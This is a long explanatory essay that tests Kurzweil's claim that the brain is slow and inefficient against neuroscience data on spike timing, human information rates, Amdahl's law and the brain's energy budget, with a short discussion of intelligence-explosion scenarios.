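# Is the brain slow and inefficient, and can engineered systems run its methods much faster?

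## The argument and what "fast" and "efficient" mean

The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts, less than most old-fashioned light bulbs. Its cells signal to one another in thousandths of a second, while the circuits in an ordinary computer work in billionths. Some writers on artificial intelligence conclude from this gap that once scientists understand how the brain works, engineers will improve on its methods and run them on electronics, producing systems that think far faster than any person can. The best known of these writers is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who spent much of his career on pattern recognition and speech software.

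He makes two claims that are easy to confuse, one about speed and one about efficiency. A machine can finish a job a thousand times faster than a brain and still use a thousand times more energy.

### Neurons, synapses and transistors

A neuron is a cell that receives signals, adds them up and sometimes sends one on. Most signals arrive on branching fibres called dendrites, and each one slightly changes the voltage across the cell's membrane. If the total change passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse about a thousandth of a second long, which travels down a single output fibre called the axon. The junction where the axon meets the next cell is a synapse. At most synapses, the spike releases chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses vary in strength, and on the standard account the brain stores much of what it learns by changing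 these strengths. Neuroscientists and engineers who compare brains with machines often count synaptic events, where one event is one spike arriving at one synapse.

Kurzweil uses round numbers of 100 billion neurons and about a thousand connections per neuron, which makes 100 trillion connections. The neuron count usually given today is about 86 billion, and some estimates of the number of synapses are several times higher than his. The figure of 20 watts is roughly right, since a resting adult uses about 100 watts and the brain takes about 20% of the body's energy. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this share an enormous metabolic investment in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

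A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. The voltage on one terminal controls whether current can flow between two others. Designers wire transistors into circuits that add, multiply and store numbers, and a modern processor has billions of transistors. A clock signal that cycles a few billion times a second synchronizes the circuits.

Any figure for how much faster electronics is than the brain depends on which electronic event is compared with which biological one. A transistor passes or blocks one current, whereas a neuron may combine thousands of inputs before it fires once, so the two are not equivalent, although loose comparisons often pair them.

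### Kurzweil's three premises

The argument appears in chapter 4 of the book by Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, a chapter about reverse engineering the brain, which means working out its methods by taking it apart and modelling it. He does not number his steps. In order, they are:

1. Scientists can discover the working principles of the brain's regions.
2. The brain carries out those principles slowly and inefficiently, because evolution could build only with cells and proteins.
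3. Once engineers understand the principles, they can refine them and run them on much faster hardware.

Kurzweil supports premise 1 with the size of the genome. The human genome contains about 800 million bytes, which he estimates would compress to 30 to 100 million, less than the program file for Microsoft Word. A design that short cannot specify every connection separately, so it must describe patterns and repeat them. His example is the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. The genome describes its basic wiring once, and the growing brain repeats that wiring billions of times. He adds that a brain region can be simpler to describe than the cells in it, much as a few formulas describe a multiplying circuit without the physics of its transistors. He also cites researcher Lloyd Watts's model of the human auditory system, which ran in real time and could locate and identify sounds.

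The genome figure supports less than Kurzweil concludes from it. It limits how much information the starting design can hold, but a short program can be very hard to understand, and by his own estimate an adult brain holds about a billion times more information than the genome. His timetable was also bold, since he expected us to have the tools to model and simulate an entire brain by the 2020s. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves objected that understanding of the brain would come far more slowly. Premise 1 has no date, though, so it could still be true if the work takes much longer.

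For premise 2, Kurzweil puts the speed ratio between contemporary electronics and the signalling between neurons at "at least one million to one". He sees "this same inefficiency in all aspects of our biology" and attributes it to the materials. Unlike engineers, evolution had to build everything from cells, and cells from a limited set of proteins, each of which has to fold up from a one-dimensional chain of amino acids.

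Kurzweil moves from a speed ratio to a verdict of inefficiency within two sentences, without discussing energy in between. A slow component might waste energy or save it, and we can't tell which from the ratio of a million. A few paragraphs later, he weakens his own verdict by granting that the brain does most of its computing in analog form, with quantities that vary continuously, and that analog computing is potentially thousands of times more efficient than digital. A few transistors, or the chemistry of a neuron, can do directly what a digital circuit needs thousands or tens of thousands of transistors to do. He thinks that the ease of programming digital machines can offset this advantage, and that engineers could also run transistors in analog mode to gain the same efficiency. Both replies may be right, but neither shows that the brain is wasteful.

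Six years earlier, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil had made much the same argument with a different explanation. He argued that evolution can modify and extend a design but cannot scrap it and start again, so animals are stuck with slow circuits. He wrote that this limit was overcome when evolution produced a species that invented a technology "a million times faster than carbon-based neurons". The two explanations are compatible, but they suggest different ways to improve on the brain. If poor materials hold the brain back, the same design should do better in better materials. If evolution is stuck with an old design, the design itself may be poor, and engineers could gain by changing it, whatever materials they use.

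The 1999 book also uses "efficient" to describe how densely knowledge is stored, which is separate from speed and energy use. Kurzweil suspected that the brain stores knowledge less densely than machines do, and that it uses about a million connections for each pattern or skill where a simple artificial network might need a thousand. He attributed the difference to redundancy, which lets the brain keep working as neurons die. If he is right, the extra connections make the brain more reliable, and it seems odd to call them waste without first asking how much reliability a machine would need.

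Premise 3 combines a claim about procedures, that engineers can refine and extend a brain region's methods before they build anything, with a claim about components, that they can then run those methods on hardware that is already much faster. Kurzweil supports the second claim by comparing computations that take billionths of a second with exchanges between neurons that take thousandths, which again gives a ratio of a million. He does not require a copy of every cell, and estimates that a simulation would take about 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second if it reproduced only what the regions do, against 10<sup>19</sup> if it followed the detailed behaviour of every synapse and dendrite.

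Kurzweil has made the same claim elsewhere. In the Edge talk *The Intelligent Universe*, he says of computers that "once you master a process it can operate much faster". In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he compares several hundred cycles a second for neural processing with several billion for digital technology. The ratio is about ten million, roughly ten times the old figure.

### What there is to measure

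At least six different quantities go by the names "fast" and "efficient".

The speed of a single part is how quickly one component does its basic action. Kurzweil's million-to-one ratio and his later comparison of cycles per second both refer to this kind of speed.

Latency is the time from the start of a task to its result. It depends on the speed of the parts and on the number of serial steps, which must follow one another because each needs the result of the last. If a task has *n* serial steps and each takes a time *t*, the latency is at least *n* × *t*, no matter how many parts the builder adds. Computers are very good at long chains of such steps. Yudkowsky calculates that a 2013 processor could run about 10<sup>14</sup> events one after another in a day. A conversation with one remark every five seconds for the last 150,000 years would contain about 10<sup>12</sup> remarks, a hundredth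 as many. He adds that a single multiplication is a fairly simple event, so the comparison overstates the processor's advantage.

Latency also includes time spent waiting. Yudkowsky observes that most laboratories close at night so that the researchers can sleep, which suggests that human thought limits how fast the work goes there. Astronomers already schedule every minute on a large telescope, so if they thought twice as fast, they would mostly still be waiting for telescope time. Faster thinking would therefore shorten the laboratory research a great deal but hardly shorten the astronomy at all.

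Throughput is the total work finished per second across all tasks running at once. The brain's throughput is high because its neurons work at the same time. Kurzweil multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations per second each and got 20 million billion calculations per second, which he called a conservatively high estimate. He used this total to forecast that a $1,000 computer would match the brain in about 2020. The millionfold advantage he claims is based instead on the speed of single parts.

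Energy per operation is the energy used by one basic step, in joules (one watt is one joule per second). This figure is meaningful only for a stated operation, since switching a transistor, multiplying two numbers and delivering a spike to a synapse are very different amounts of work. Energy per task is the energy used by the whole job, which is the energy per operation times the number of operations, plus overheads such as cooling and idle circuits. Energy efficiency is the inverse of either figure, the work done per joule, and it also requires stating the kind of work. A better method lowers the energy per task without changing the energy per operation.

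The sixth quantity is the amount of data, or number of examples, a system needs to reach a given level of skill. A system can be quick at every step and still need an enormous number of examples. Kurzweil's company spent years training one research computer on thousands of hours of recorded speech. His answer is that once one machine has learned, others can load the result in seconds, whereas each child has to start again. This is a good answer for skills that many machines will share, and it would hold even if silicon were no faster than neurons, but it does not reduce the number of examples the first machine needs.

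An example with invented numbers shows how much the measures can differ. The fast machine has one part, which takes a step every billionth of a second and uses 10 nanojoules (billionths of a joule) per step. The slow machine has a million parts, each of which takes a step every thousandth of a second and uses 1 nanojoule per step. Idle parts use no energy. Each machine does two jobs, one of ten million independent steps and one of ten thousand steps that must go in order.

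| Measure | Fast machine | Slow machine |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one part to take one step | 1 nanosecond | 1 millisecond |
| Throughput with every part busy | 1 billion steps a second | 1 billion steps a second |
| Latency, ten million independent steps | 10 milliseconds | 10 milliseconds |
| Latency, ten thousand serial steps | 10 microseconds | 10 seconds |
| Energy per step | 10 nanojoules | 1 nanojoule |
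| Energy for the ten million steps | 100 millijoules | 10 millijoules |

The parts differ in speed by a million to one, which is Kurzweil's ratio. Both machines finish the first job at the same time, but the fast one uses ten times the energy. On the second job, the fast machine is a million times faster and still uses ten times as much energy per step.

Suppose engineers find a way to do the first job in a hundredth of the steps, and the slow machine cannot use it because its wiring is fixed. The fast machine then needs 1 millijoule where the slow one needs 10. It uses less energy per task even though it uses more per operation, and the whole gain comes from the method, which is the "refine" half of premise 3.

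The brain Kurzweil described in 1999 resembles the slow machine. He thought the brain did a great job on problems that suit massive parallelism, such as recognising patterns, but was "only mediocre" at long sequential reasoning. If he was right, how much faster an engineered system could be depends on the task and can't be given as a single ratio.

### Who relies on the argument, and why

Kurzweil uses the argument to help support a larger forecast, that machines will far surpass human intelligence soon after they match it. He also cites a similar view from the roboticist Hans Moravec, which applies premises 2 and 3 to the whole body. Moravec held that people will remain "second-class robots" however well they adjust their biology, because biology cannot match what engineers will build once they understand its principles.

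The argument also matters to people who study the intelligence explosion. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a machine better than any human at designing machines would design a still better one, and so on. Yudkowsky asks how much such a machine would gain by using its intelligence to improve itself, and borrows the number *k* from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

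He sketches three cases. In the "fizzle", each improvement makes the next one harder to find and minds built in silicon are much like minds built in carbon, so progress stalls. In the "combustion", silicon again makes no special difference, and AI gradually speeds up growth across the whole economy. In the "explosion", growth should be much steeper than anything in the human record, because a machine could change itself in ways people never could. People invented farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the low-level procedures their neurons follow, and a machine could do all three.

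How much steeper depends partly on how much room for improvement the brain leaves. If neurons are a million times slower than they need to be and their methods are also clumsy, a machine that matches a person could improve much further on existing hardware. If the brain is already near the best that physics allows, as the AI writer Jacob Cannell argues, there is much less room for rapid gains of this kind.

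Yudkowsky later put less weight on raw speed. At seventeen he used to ask people what would happen once computers, doubling in speed every eighteen months, were doing the research. By 2013 he thought faster hardware was unlikely to be a key continuing factor in an intelligence explosion, and noted that the serial speed of processors had hardly risen since 2004. He also thought the first advanced AI might be slow, because it might already use a large share of the world's computing power. He expected most of the gains to come from better algorithms and from spreading onto more machines.

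## How slow neurons are, and how slow thought is

Kurzweil gets his ratio of a million by assuming that a neuron's basic action takes about a thousandth of a second. A single spike takes roughly that long, but the signal also has to reach the next cell and make it fire, which usually takes several times longer.

### What sets a neuron's pace

The voltage inside a resting neuron is about 70 millivolts (thousandths of a volt) lower than in the fluid outside. The cell's membrane contains ion channels, which are proteins with a pore that opens to let ions (charged atoms) through. When inputs push the voltage past the threshold, sodium channels open within a fraction of a millisecond and positive sodium ions flow in, which raises the voltage further and opens more channels. The sodium channels then block themselves, slower potassium channels open, and potassium flows out until the voltage is back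 near its resting level. At every stage, proteins have to change shape and ions have to drift through water, whereas in a transistor only electrons move, and they travel a far shorter distance.

After a spike, the sodium channels can't reopen straight away. For about a millisecond, no input will make the neuron fire again, and for a few milliseconds more, only an unusually strong input will. This recovery period limits even the fastest neurons to about 1,000 spikes a second.

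At a chemical synapse, the arriving spike opens calcium channels, and the calcium causes small packets of transmitter to empty into the gap between the cells. The transmitter diffuses across the gap and opens channels in the receiving neuron. These steps add a delay of about 0.5 to 1 millisecond.

Summing the inputs often takes longest. A single synapse typically shifts the voltage by less than a millivolt, while the threshold may be 10 or 20 millivolts away, so many inputs have to arrive close together. The charge from each input leaks away over roughly 10 to 20 milliseconds, and the neuron adds up whatever arrives in that window. A strong burst of input can bring the neuron to threshold much sooner. Five to ten milliseconds is therefore a more realistic estimate than one millisecond for each step from one neuron to the next.

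The spike must also travel down the axon, where each patch of membrane triggers the next. Many axons have a fatty wrapping called myelin, which lets the signal skip between gaps in the wrapping. Jacob Cannell's forum essay *Brain Efficiency* gives a signal speed of about 100 metres a second for the fastest of these axons and roughly half the speed of light for computer wires. Signals in thin axons without myelin may travel at only half a metre a second.

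| Path | Speed | Time to cross 10 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Thin axon without myelin | 0.5 metres a second | 200 milliseconds |
| Medium axon with myelin | 10 metres a second | 10 milliseconds |
| Fastest axon | 100 metres a second | 1 millisecond |
| Wire at half the speed of light | 150 million metres a second | 0.67 nanoseconds |

A signal in the wire travels 1.5 million times as fast as in the fastest axon and 300 million times as fast as in the slowest. Long wires on a real chip can be several times slower than this, because they have resistance and need amplifiers along the way. *Brain Efficiency* also points out that, by coincidence, a signal travels about 10 cm along the fastest axons in the time of one spike and about 10 cm along a wire in one clock cycle. A signal therefore needs about as many clock cycles to cross a brain-sized computer as it needs spike times to cross a brain.

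Most of the time, most neurons fire far below the ceiling of 1,000 spikes a second. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives a typical average of a few spikes a second in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) uses 0.7 a second for the whole brain. Spikes use energy, which is probably why there are so few of them. A clock rate of a billion cycles a second is a million times the peak firing rate and more than a billion times the average of 0.7. The peak rate is the better guide to how soon a neuron can respond, but the average is better for estimating how much work the brain does in a second.

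### Recognising a picture in 150 milliseconds

Although neurons are slow, people can do some things surprisingly quickly. In *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996) flashed photographs for 20 milliseconds each and asked people to respond only if a picture contained an animal. The participants had not seen the photographs before, and they got about 94% right. Reaction times include the time it takes to move a hand, so the researchers also recorded electrical signals from the scalp. The signals for pictures with and without animals began to differ about 150 milliseconds after the flash, and the researchers concluded that the visual processing takes less time than that.

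Brain signals may differ between animal photographs and others because the photographs differ in colour or texture, not because the brain has recognised an animal. *The power of the feed-forward sweep*, by the vision scientist Rufin VanRullen, describes a test of this. People looked for animals in one block of pictures and vehicles in the next, so the same photograph was sometimes a target and sometimes not. Differences at 75 to 80 milliseconds depended on the kind of picture, whereas those from about 150 milliseconds depended on whether it was a target. The later signal therefore seems to reflect the decision people had to make.

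In later versions of the task, the fastest reliable hand responses took about 260 milliseconds, according to *Opinion on the event-related potential signature of automatic detection of violated regularity*. When people responded by moving their eyes towards the animal, the fastest reliable responses took 120 milliseconds. Some information about the animal must therefore reach the eye-movement system before the 150-millisecond signal appears.

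Practice doesn't seem to speed up visual categorization. In *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization* (2001), Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues trained people on a set of photographs for three weeks, but the participants still processed those photographs no faster than new ones. The researchers concluded that the processing has a number of stages that "cannot be compressed", which is what we would expect if the delays come from the cells and the wiring.

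In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used timings like these to estimate how many steps the brain can take in a row during a task. A neuron needs a few milliseconds for each step, and people carry out complex acts of perception and language in a few hundred milliseconds. If a step takes 5 milliseconds and the task takes half a second, there is time for only 100 steps in a row. The brain therefore can't be running an ordinary computer program with millions of instructions one after another.

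The limit is even tighter for Thorpe's task. A signal takes an average of 60 milliseconds to get from the eye to the brain, according to a set of timings in *Neurophysiological constraints on the eye-mind link*. That leaves about 90 of the 150 milliseconds, enough for 9 to 18 steps at 5 to 10 milliseconds each.

The 100-step argument limits only the number of steps that can happen one after another. Billions of neurons can work during each step, and one neuron may do a lot of calculation in its dendrites before it fires, so the total work could still be enormous. The argument also applies only to quick tasks. Someone who spends a week on a proof has time for more than 100 million steps of 5 milliseconds.

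The short chain helps Kurzweil's argument. If the method for recognising an animal really has 100 steps or fewer, a machine that took a nanosecond per step could finish in 100 nanoseconds. But it would need enough hardware to do all the work of each step at once, which is most of the difficulty.

### Ten bits a second

Deliberate behaviour is much slower than perception might suggest. Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister estimate that a person's actions carry about 10 bits of information a second. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so a choice among 1,024 such options takes 10 bits. Meister told The Transmitter that one way to think about the measure is as the number of binary decisions you can make in a second.

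The researchers calculate the figure for a task by working out how many different actions a person could have taken, allowing for some being more likely than others, and dividing the resulting number of bits by the time taken. An expert typist types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. Because English is predictable, each character carries only about 1 bit, which makes 10 bits a second. Small differences in how hard the typist hits a key don't count, because they don't change the text.

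Typists might be limited by their fingers, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks where people take in information without doing much with their hands. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, at a rate of 11.8 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds reached about 18 bits a second, and one who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes reached about 5.

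*Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* traces the approach to the psychologist William Hick, who in 1952 varied the number of options in a simple choice task. He found that reaction time rises in proportion to the logarithm of that number, so each doubling of the options adds the same delay. Zheng and Meister put the rate for this kind of experiment at about 5 bits a second, so each doubling adds about a fifth of a second.

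Ten bits a second is a round number for a fairly wide range. The rates in Zheng and Meister's own table start at about 5 bits a second and reach 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. The table lists speech at 39 but listening to English at 13, even though a listener has to keep up with a speaker. Part of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites estimates for speech of 39 bits a second at the level of sounds and about 13 at the level of words.

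A more serious objection is that the estimate leaves out most of what the nervous system does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate". But he found the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Xie and Alanwar (2026) report in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that he and his colleague J. Andrew Pruszynski made the same objection in print, saying that the unconscious control of movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system.

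The measure counts a person's choices but not the physical work of carrying them out. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, observes that someone solving a Rubik's cube has to choose only which face to turn, but the turn itself involves finger positions, grip, many muscles and constant correction by touch. Jiang also leaves open the possibility that plans or meanings form inside the brain faster than people can express them, since every measurement so far comes from behaviour.

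Zheng and Meister consider whether people might absorb much more information without being aware of it. Their example is kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly rewired itself to suit. The stripes covered a range of about 40 degrees, while the natural world covers 180, so even a perfect adjustment would amount to log<sub>2</sub>(180/40), or about 2 bits. But this is only one simple kind of learning, and the example doesn't rule out that learning to walk or to recognise hundreds of faces might need far more.

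Another problem with using 10 bits a second as the speed of thought is that it measures only the result of thinking. A chess player who spends ten minutes choosing among 30 legal moves produces at most 5 bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit a second, but may have been thinking hard the whole time. The estimate shows how slowly people make deliberate choices, but it doesn't measure how many operations the brain performs to make them.

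Slow neurons don't seem to fully explain the low rate. Zheng and Meister calculate that a spike carries about 2 bits, so one cortical neuron firing a few times a second transmits roughly 10 bits a second, the same rate as the whole person. The 6 million colour-sensing cells in one eye can pass on about 1.6 billion bits a second, over 100 million times more than the person acts on. The retina and the visual cortex process these signals in parallel, whereas deliberate thought seems to take one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although exploring them all at once would be a great advantage.

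If that is right, engineers could improve on human thought without faster parts by building a system that follows many lines of thought at once. It would do more thinking in the same time, but each line of thought would still be as slow as a person's.

### Does the ratio of a million carry over to thinking?

Kurzweil's ratio would carry over to a whole task only if the machine needed no more serial steps than the brain. Suppose the brain takes *n*<sub>b</sub> steps of length *t*<sub>b</sub>, and the machine takes *n*<sub>m</sub> steps of length *t*<sub>m</sub>. Then

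speed advantage = (*t*<sub>b</sub> / *t*<sub>m</sub>) × (*n*<sub>b</sub> / *n*<sub>m</sub>)

Kurzweil's ratio compares the time per step, but the overall speedup also depends on how many steps the brain and the machine each need. If the brain takes 100 steps of 5 milliseconds and the machine takes 100 steps of 1 nanosecond, the machine is 5 million times faster. If the machine needs a million steps, it is only 500 times faster.

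The second bracket can also favour the machine. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers on paper takes most people a few minutes. A processor does it in a few nanoseconds, which is tens of billions of times faster, because it has a circuit made for the job, while people have to work through a long series of slow, deliberate steps. The brain does have circuits for recognising faces, so we should not expect the same advantage there.

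A synapse roughly multiplies when it weights an incoming signal, and a digital multiplier needs thousands of transistors to match even one synapse. The brain also has a separate synapse for every connection, while a chip usually has far fewer multipliers than connections to simulate, so each multiplier has to process many connections in turn.

Olin-Ammentorp's figures of 0.7 spikes a second and 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses imply 70 trillion to 700 trillion synaptic events a second. Even at the lower count, a circuit that handled one event per nanosecond would need about 19 hours to simulate one second of brain activity. Each of its steps would be a million times shorter than a spike, but the simulation would run 70,000 times slower than a real brain. Matching the brain's speed would take 70,000 such circuits working in parallel, and running a million times faster would take 70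 billion.

Kurzweil accepts much of this. In *How to Make a Mind*, Kurzweil (2013) writes that electronic circuits are "millions of times faster" than biological ones, but that engineers will at first need all of that speed to make up for how much less their computers do in parallel. He still expects a digital version of the neocortex, the part of the brain he thinks is responsible for ideas, to end up much faster than ours. This concession fits badly with his use of the ratio elsewhere, where he writes as if engineers could simply gain the full speed advantage.

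Since then, chips have become far more parallel. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that by 2021 a single graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI systems, could do enough arithmetic to evaluate a brain-sized network at the brain's speed. But its memory could hold less than a thousandth of the network's connection strengths. Storing the network would therefore take about 1,000 chips, which together could run about 1,000 copies of it at once.

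They could not easily run one copy 1,000 times faster instead. The Nvidia H100, a graphics processor from 2022, has 80 billion bytes of main memory and can read up to 3.3 trillion bytes a second, according to Olin-Ammentorp. Reading the whole memory once takes about 24 milliseconds. If a network filled the memory of these chips and every step of the simulation used every connection, it could take only about 41 steps a second. Matching human speed would take 200 steps a second, assuming neural steps of 5 milliseconds, so one simulated mind would run at about a fifth of human speed. Many copies can share each memory read, a technique called batching, because the chip can use a connection strength for all of them once it has read it.

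This calculation overstates the work a machine must do, because most neurons are silent at any moment and a program that skipped them would have much less to read. Engineers can also use more chips and store less on each, although the chips then have to exchange signals more often. A large speed advantage is still possible, but it requires far more parallel hardware and much faster access to memory, not just faster transistors.

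### A mind sped up a million times

Some writers, including Yudkowsky, ask us to imagine a human mind that runs a million times faster than normal. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so such a mind would live through a year in about 32 seconds. Yudkowsky adds that it would live through a thousand years in less than nine hours.

The thought experiment assumes that every part of the mind speeds up by the same factor, including the links between the parts. A signal in a wire could cross 10 cm in less than a nanosecond, which would feel like less than a millisecond to the sped-up mind, so a machine the size of a brain would have no trouble with communication delays. If the same mind ran on chips spread across a 50-metre hall, a signal in optical fibre would take about a quarter of a microsecond to cross it, which would feel like a quarter of a second. A thought that needed 20 crossings would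 seem to take five seconds. Energy and heat would also be a serious problem at such speeds.

Everything outside the mind would seem almost to have stopped. One second would feel like eleven and a half days, so if a person paused for ten seconds before replying, the mind would feel it had waited nearly four months. An hour-long laboratory test would seem to last 114 years. If the mind worked through a human body, even reaching for a cup would seem to take more than a week.

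Human brains don't face this mismatch, perhaps because they evolved to control muscles. As mammals evolved, their brains grew several thousandfold in volume, but Jiang reports that the rhythms of their electrical activity hardly changed. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has suggested that muscles help set the speed of these rhythms. Muscle proteins are much the same in all mammals, so the brain's commands have to arrive within similar windows of time. An animal that thought a million times faster than it could move would gain little from most of the extra speed.

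The same is true of any job that combines thinking with waiting. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that the parts of a program that must run in sequence limit how much it can gain from extra processors. The formula that now bears his name works for any mixture of work that speeds up and work that doesn't. If a fraction *p* of the original time becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, then

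overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

A project might take 1,000 hours, with 990 spent thinking and 10 spent waiting for an experiment to finish, so *p* is 0.99. If thought were a million times faster, the thinking would take less than four seconds, but the experiment would still take 10 hours. The project would therefore finish about 100 times sooner. Speeding up thought by another factor of a million would save less than four more seconds.

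| Share of the time that can't be sped up | Overall gain when the rest runs a million times faster |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 1% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 999 |
| 0.0001% | 500,000 |

To get even half of the millionfold advantage, only about one millionth of the work can stay slow. Some work might come close, such as proving theorems or writing software that a computer can check quickly. Growing cells, building factories and testing drugs on people would not, and neither would anything that depends on people deciding at their usual speed.

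Amdahl's formula treats the split between thinking and waiting as fixed, but a fast mind would have good reason to change it. It could spend what felt like years choosing the most informative experiment, replace some tests with simulations and run others side by side. If it cut the 10 hours of waiting in the example to one, the project would go about 1,000 times faster instead of 100. Almost all of the extra gain would come from better planning, and the gain would be just as large if the machine thought only 100,000 times faster than a person.

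## Where the brain wastes energy and where evolution has economised

Kurzweil's second premise is that the brain is inefficient as well as slow. Biologists have worked out in some detail how the brain uses its 20 watts, so we can test the claim about efficiency separately from the one about speed.

### Where the energy goes

Cells power almost everything they do with ATP, a small molecule that releases energy when an enzyme splits it. Brain cells make about 30 molecules of ATP from each molecule of glucose. Splitting one ATP molecule releases about 20 *kT* (Yanagida, Fujita and Iwaki, 2025, *The Demon Hidden Behind Life's Ultra-Energy-Efficient Information Processing*), where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. *kT* is roughly the energy of a molecule's random motion. At body temperature, a billion ATP molecules supply about 0.09 nanojoules.

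Much of the brain's ATP is used to pump ions. A protein in the neuron's membrane pumps out the sodium that flows in, using one ATP molecule for every three sodium ions. In 2001 David Attwell and Simon Laughlin used this ratio to draw up an energy budget for rodent grey matter, the tissue that holds the cell bodies, dendrites and synapses. They estimated how many ions cross the membrane at each stage of signalling and converted the total into ATP. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) restates their estimates as 47% of the energy for spikes, 34% for the currents that spikes cause in receiving neurons, 13% for resting voltages and 3% for recycling the transmitter glutamate.

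Later work identified synapses, rather than spikes, as the largest use of energy. According to the review *Synapses*, Attwell and Laughlin had based their estimate of the energy per spike partly on the squid giant axon, which is less efficient than vertebrate axons. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* adds that they probably underestimated the chance that a synapse releases its transmitter. Jamadar and colleagues use a newer energy budget that attributes 49% of grey-matter energy use to synaptic transmission and 9% to spikes. Signalling of all kinds uses about 70% of the energy in grey matter but only 18% in white matter, which consists mainly of long axons with myelin. White matter uses most of its energy to maintain resting voltages.

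In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) adapted the rodent figures to the human cortex, where neurons have longer fibres and about 17,500 synapses each. He estimated that one spike uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules, or about 0.2 nanojoules, which is 3.3 times as much as in a rat. About half of this energy goes to currents in the receiving neurons and a third to carrying the spike along the axon.

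Lennie then worked backwards from the fuel supply to see how many spikes the cortex can afford. Its glucose use implies about 3.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> ATP molecules a minute. He allotted half of these to the ion pumps and subtracted what the cells need for their resting voltages, which left 3.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> a minute for spikes. The pumps use about 2.2 billion ATP molecules per spike and the cortex has about 19 billion neurons, so

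average rate = 3.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> / (60 × 2.2 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 1.9 × 10<sup>10</sup>) ≈ 0.16 spikes a second

The estimated firing rate depends heavily on the pumps' share of the energy. If they take 40% instead of 50%, the rate falls to 0.02 spikes a second. When Lennie chose every assumption to lower the energy needed per spike, the rate rose to 0.94, still less than one spike a second. If a strong signal means 10 spikes in a fifth of a second, his main estimate allows only 1 neuron in 312 to send one at any moment. If cortical neurons averaged 13 spikes a second, the cortex would use more energy than the whole body normally does.

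### Communication costs more than computation

Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, concluded that the cortex uses far more energy to send messages than to work things out. By computation they mean the work a neuron does in combining its inputs until it reaches threshold, and by communication the work of sending spikes down axons and releasing transmitter. By these definitions, computation in the cortex uses only about 0.1 watts of ATP. An earlier version of the work, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, puts long-distance communication at 3.5 watts.

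The ratio of 35 depends heavily on how the researchers separate computation from communication. A still earlier draft, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), put computation at 0.2 watts and the ratio at just over 20. In an analysis of single neurons, Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) defined computation so narrowly that communication took 99.998% of the energy, a ratio of about 50,000. The finding that communication uses more energy than computation looks more secure than the size of the ratio, since it held in each analysis.

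If the brain uses 35 times as much energy to send signals as its neurons use to add up their inputs, eliminating the energy used for adding would reduce the combined total by less than 3%. Large savings would have to come from sending fewer signals, sending them over shorter distances or using a carrier that requires less energy than sodium ions.

### Hard thinking costs little extra

The brain uses barely more energy when concentrating on a difficult problem than at rest, even though concentrating feels like hard work. Jamadar and colleagues reviewed studies that tracked glucose and blood flow in people's brains and concluded that a demanding task raises energy use by only about 5%. For a 20-watt brain, that is about one watt. *The restless brain* gives a similar figure, often less than 5%, and traces the observation back to work by Louis Sokoloff and Seymour Kety more than half a century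 ago.

A mental task adds one watt to the nineteen the brain already uses, and those nineteen also do useful work. A resting person still sees, remembers, plans and worries. In Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?*, the neuroscientist Jordan Theriault says that most of the energy goes on managing the body and finding a way through a complicated environment. A machine that only proved theorems could drop many of these jobs, but it would then be doing less work rather than the same work more efficiently.

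Some of the background activity may also keep the brain ready to respond quickly. Jamadar and colleagues describe theoretical work in which a quieter brain would use less energy but would respond more slowly when a task began.

The way the brain gets extra energy for a task is a surer sign of waste. Theriault et al. (2023) point out that stimulation triggers an inefficient form of metabolism. Active regions increase their use of glucose by more than their use of oxygen, so they break down some of the glucose by glycolysis alone, which yields 2 ATP molecules per glucose instead of about 30. Glycolysis starts quickly and also supplies raw materials for building cell parts, so the inefficiency may have a purpose, but it still increases the energy used per thought.

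### The cost of a bit in a fly's eye

None of these figures measures how much information the brain gets for its energy. In 1998 Laughlin, Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck and John Anderson calculated this for cells in the blowfly's eye. These cells are well suited to such measurements because researchers can record their voltages while showing the fly a flickering light, and the cells signal with smoothly varying voltages, which are easier to analyse than spikes.

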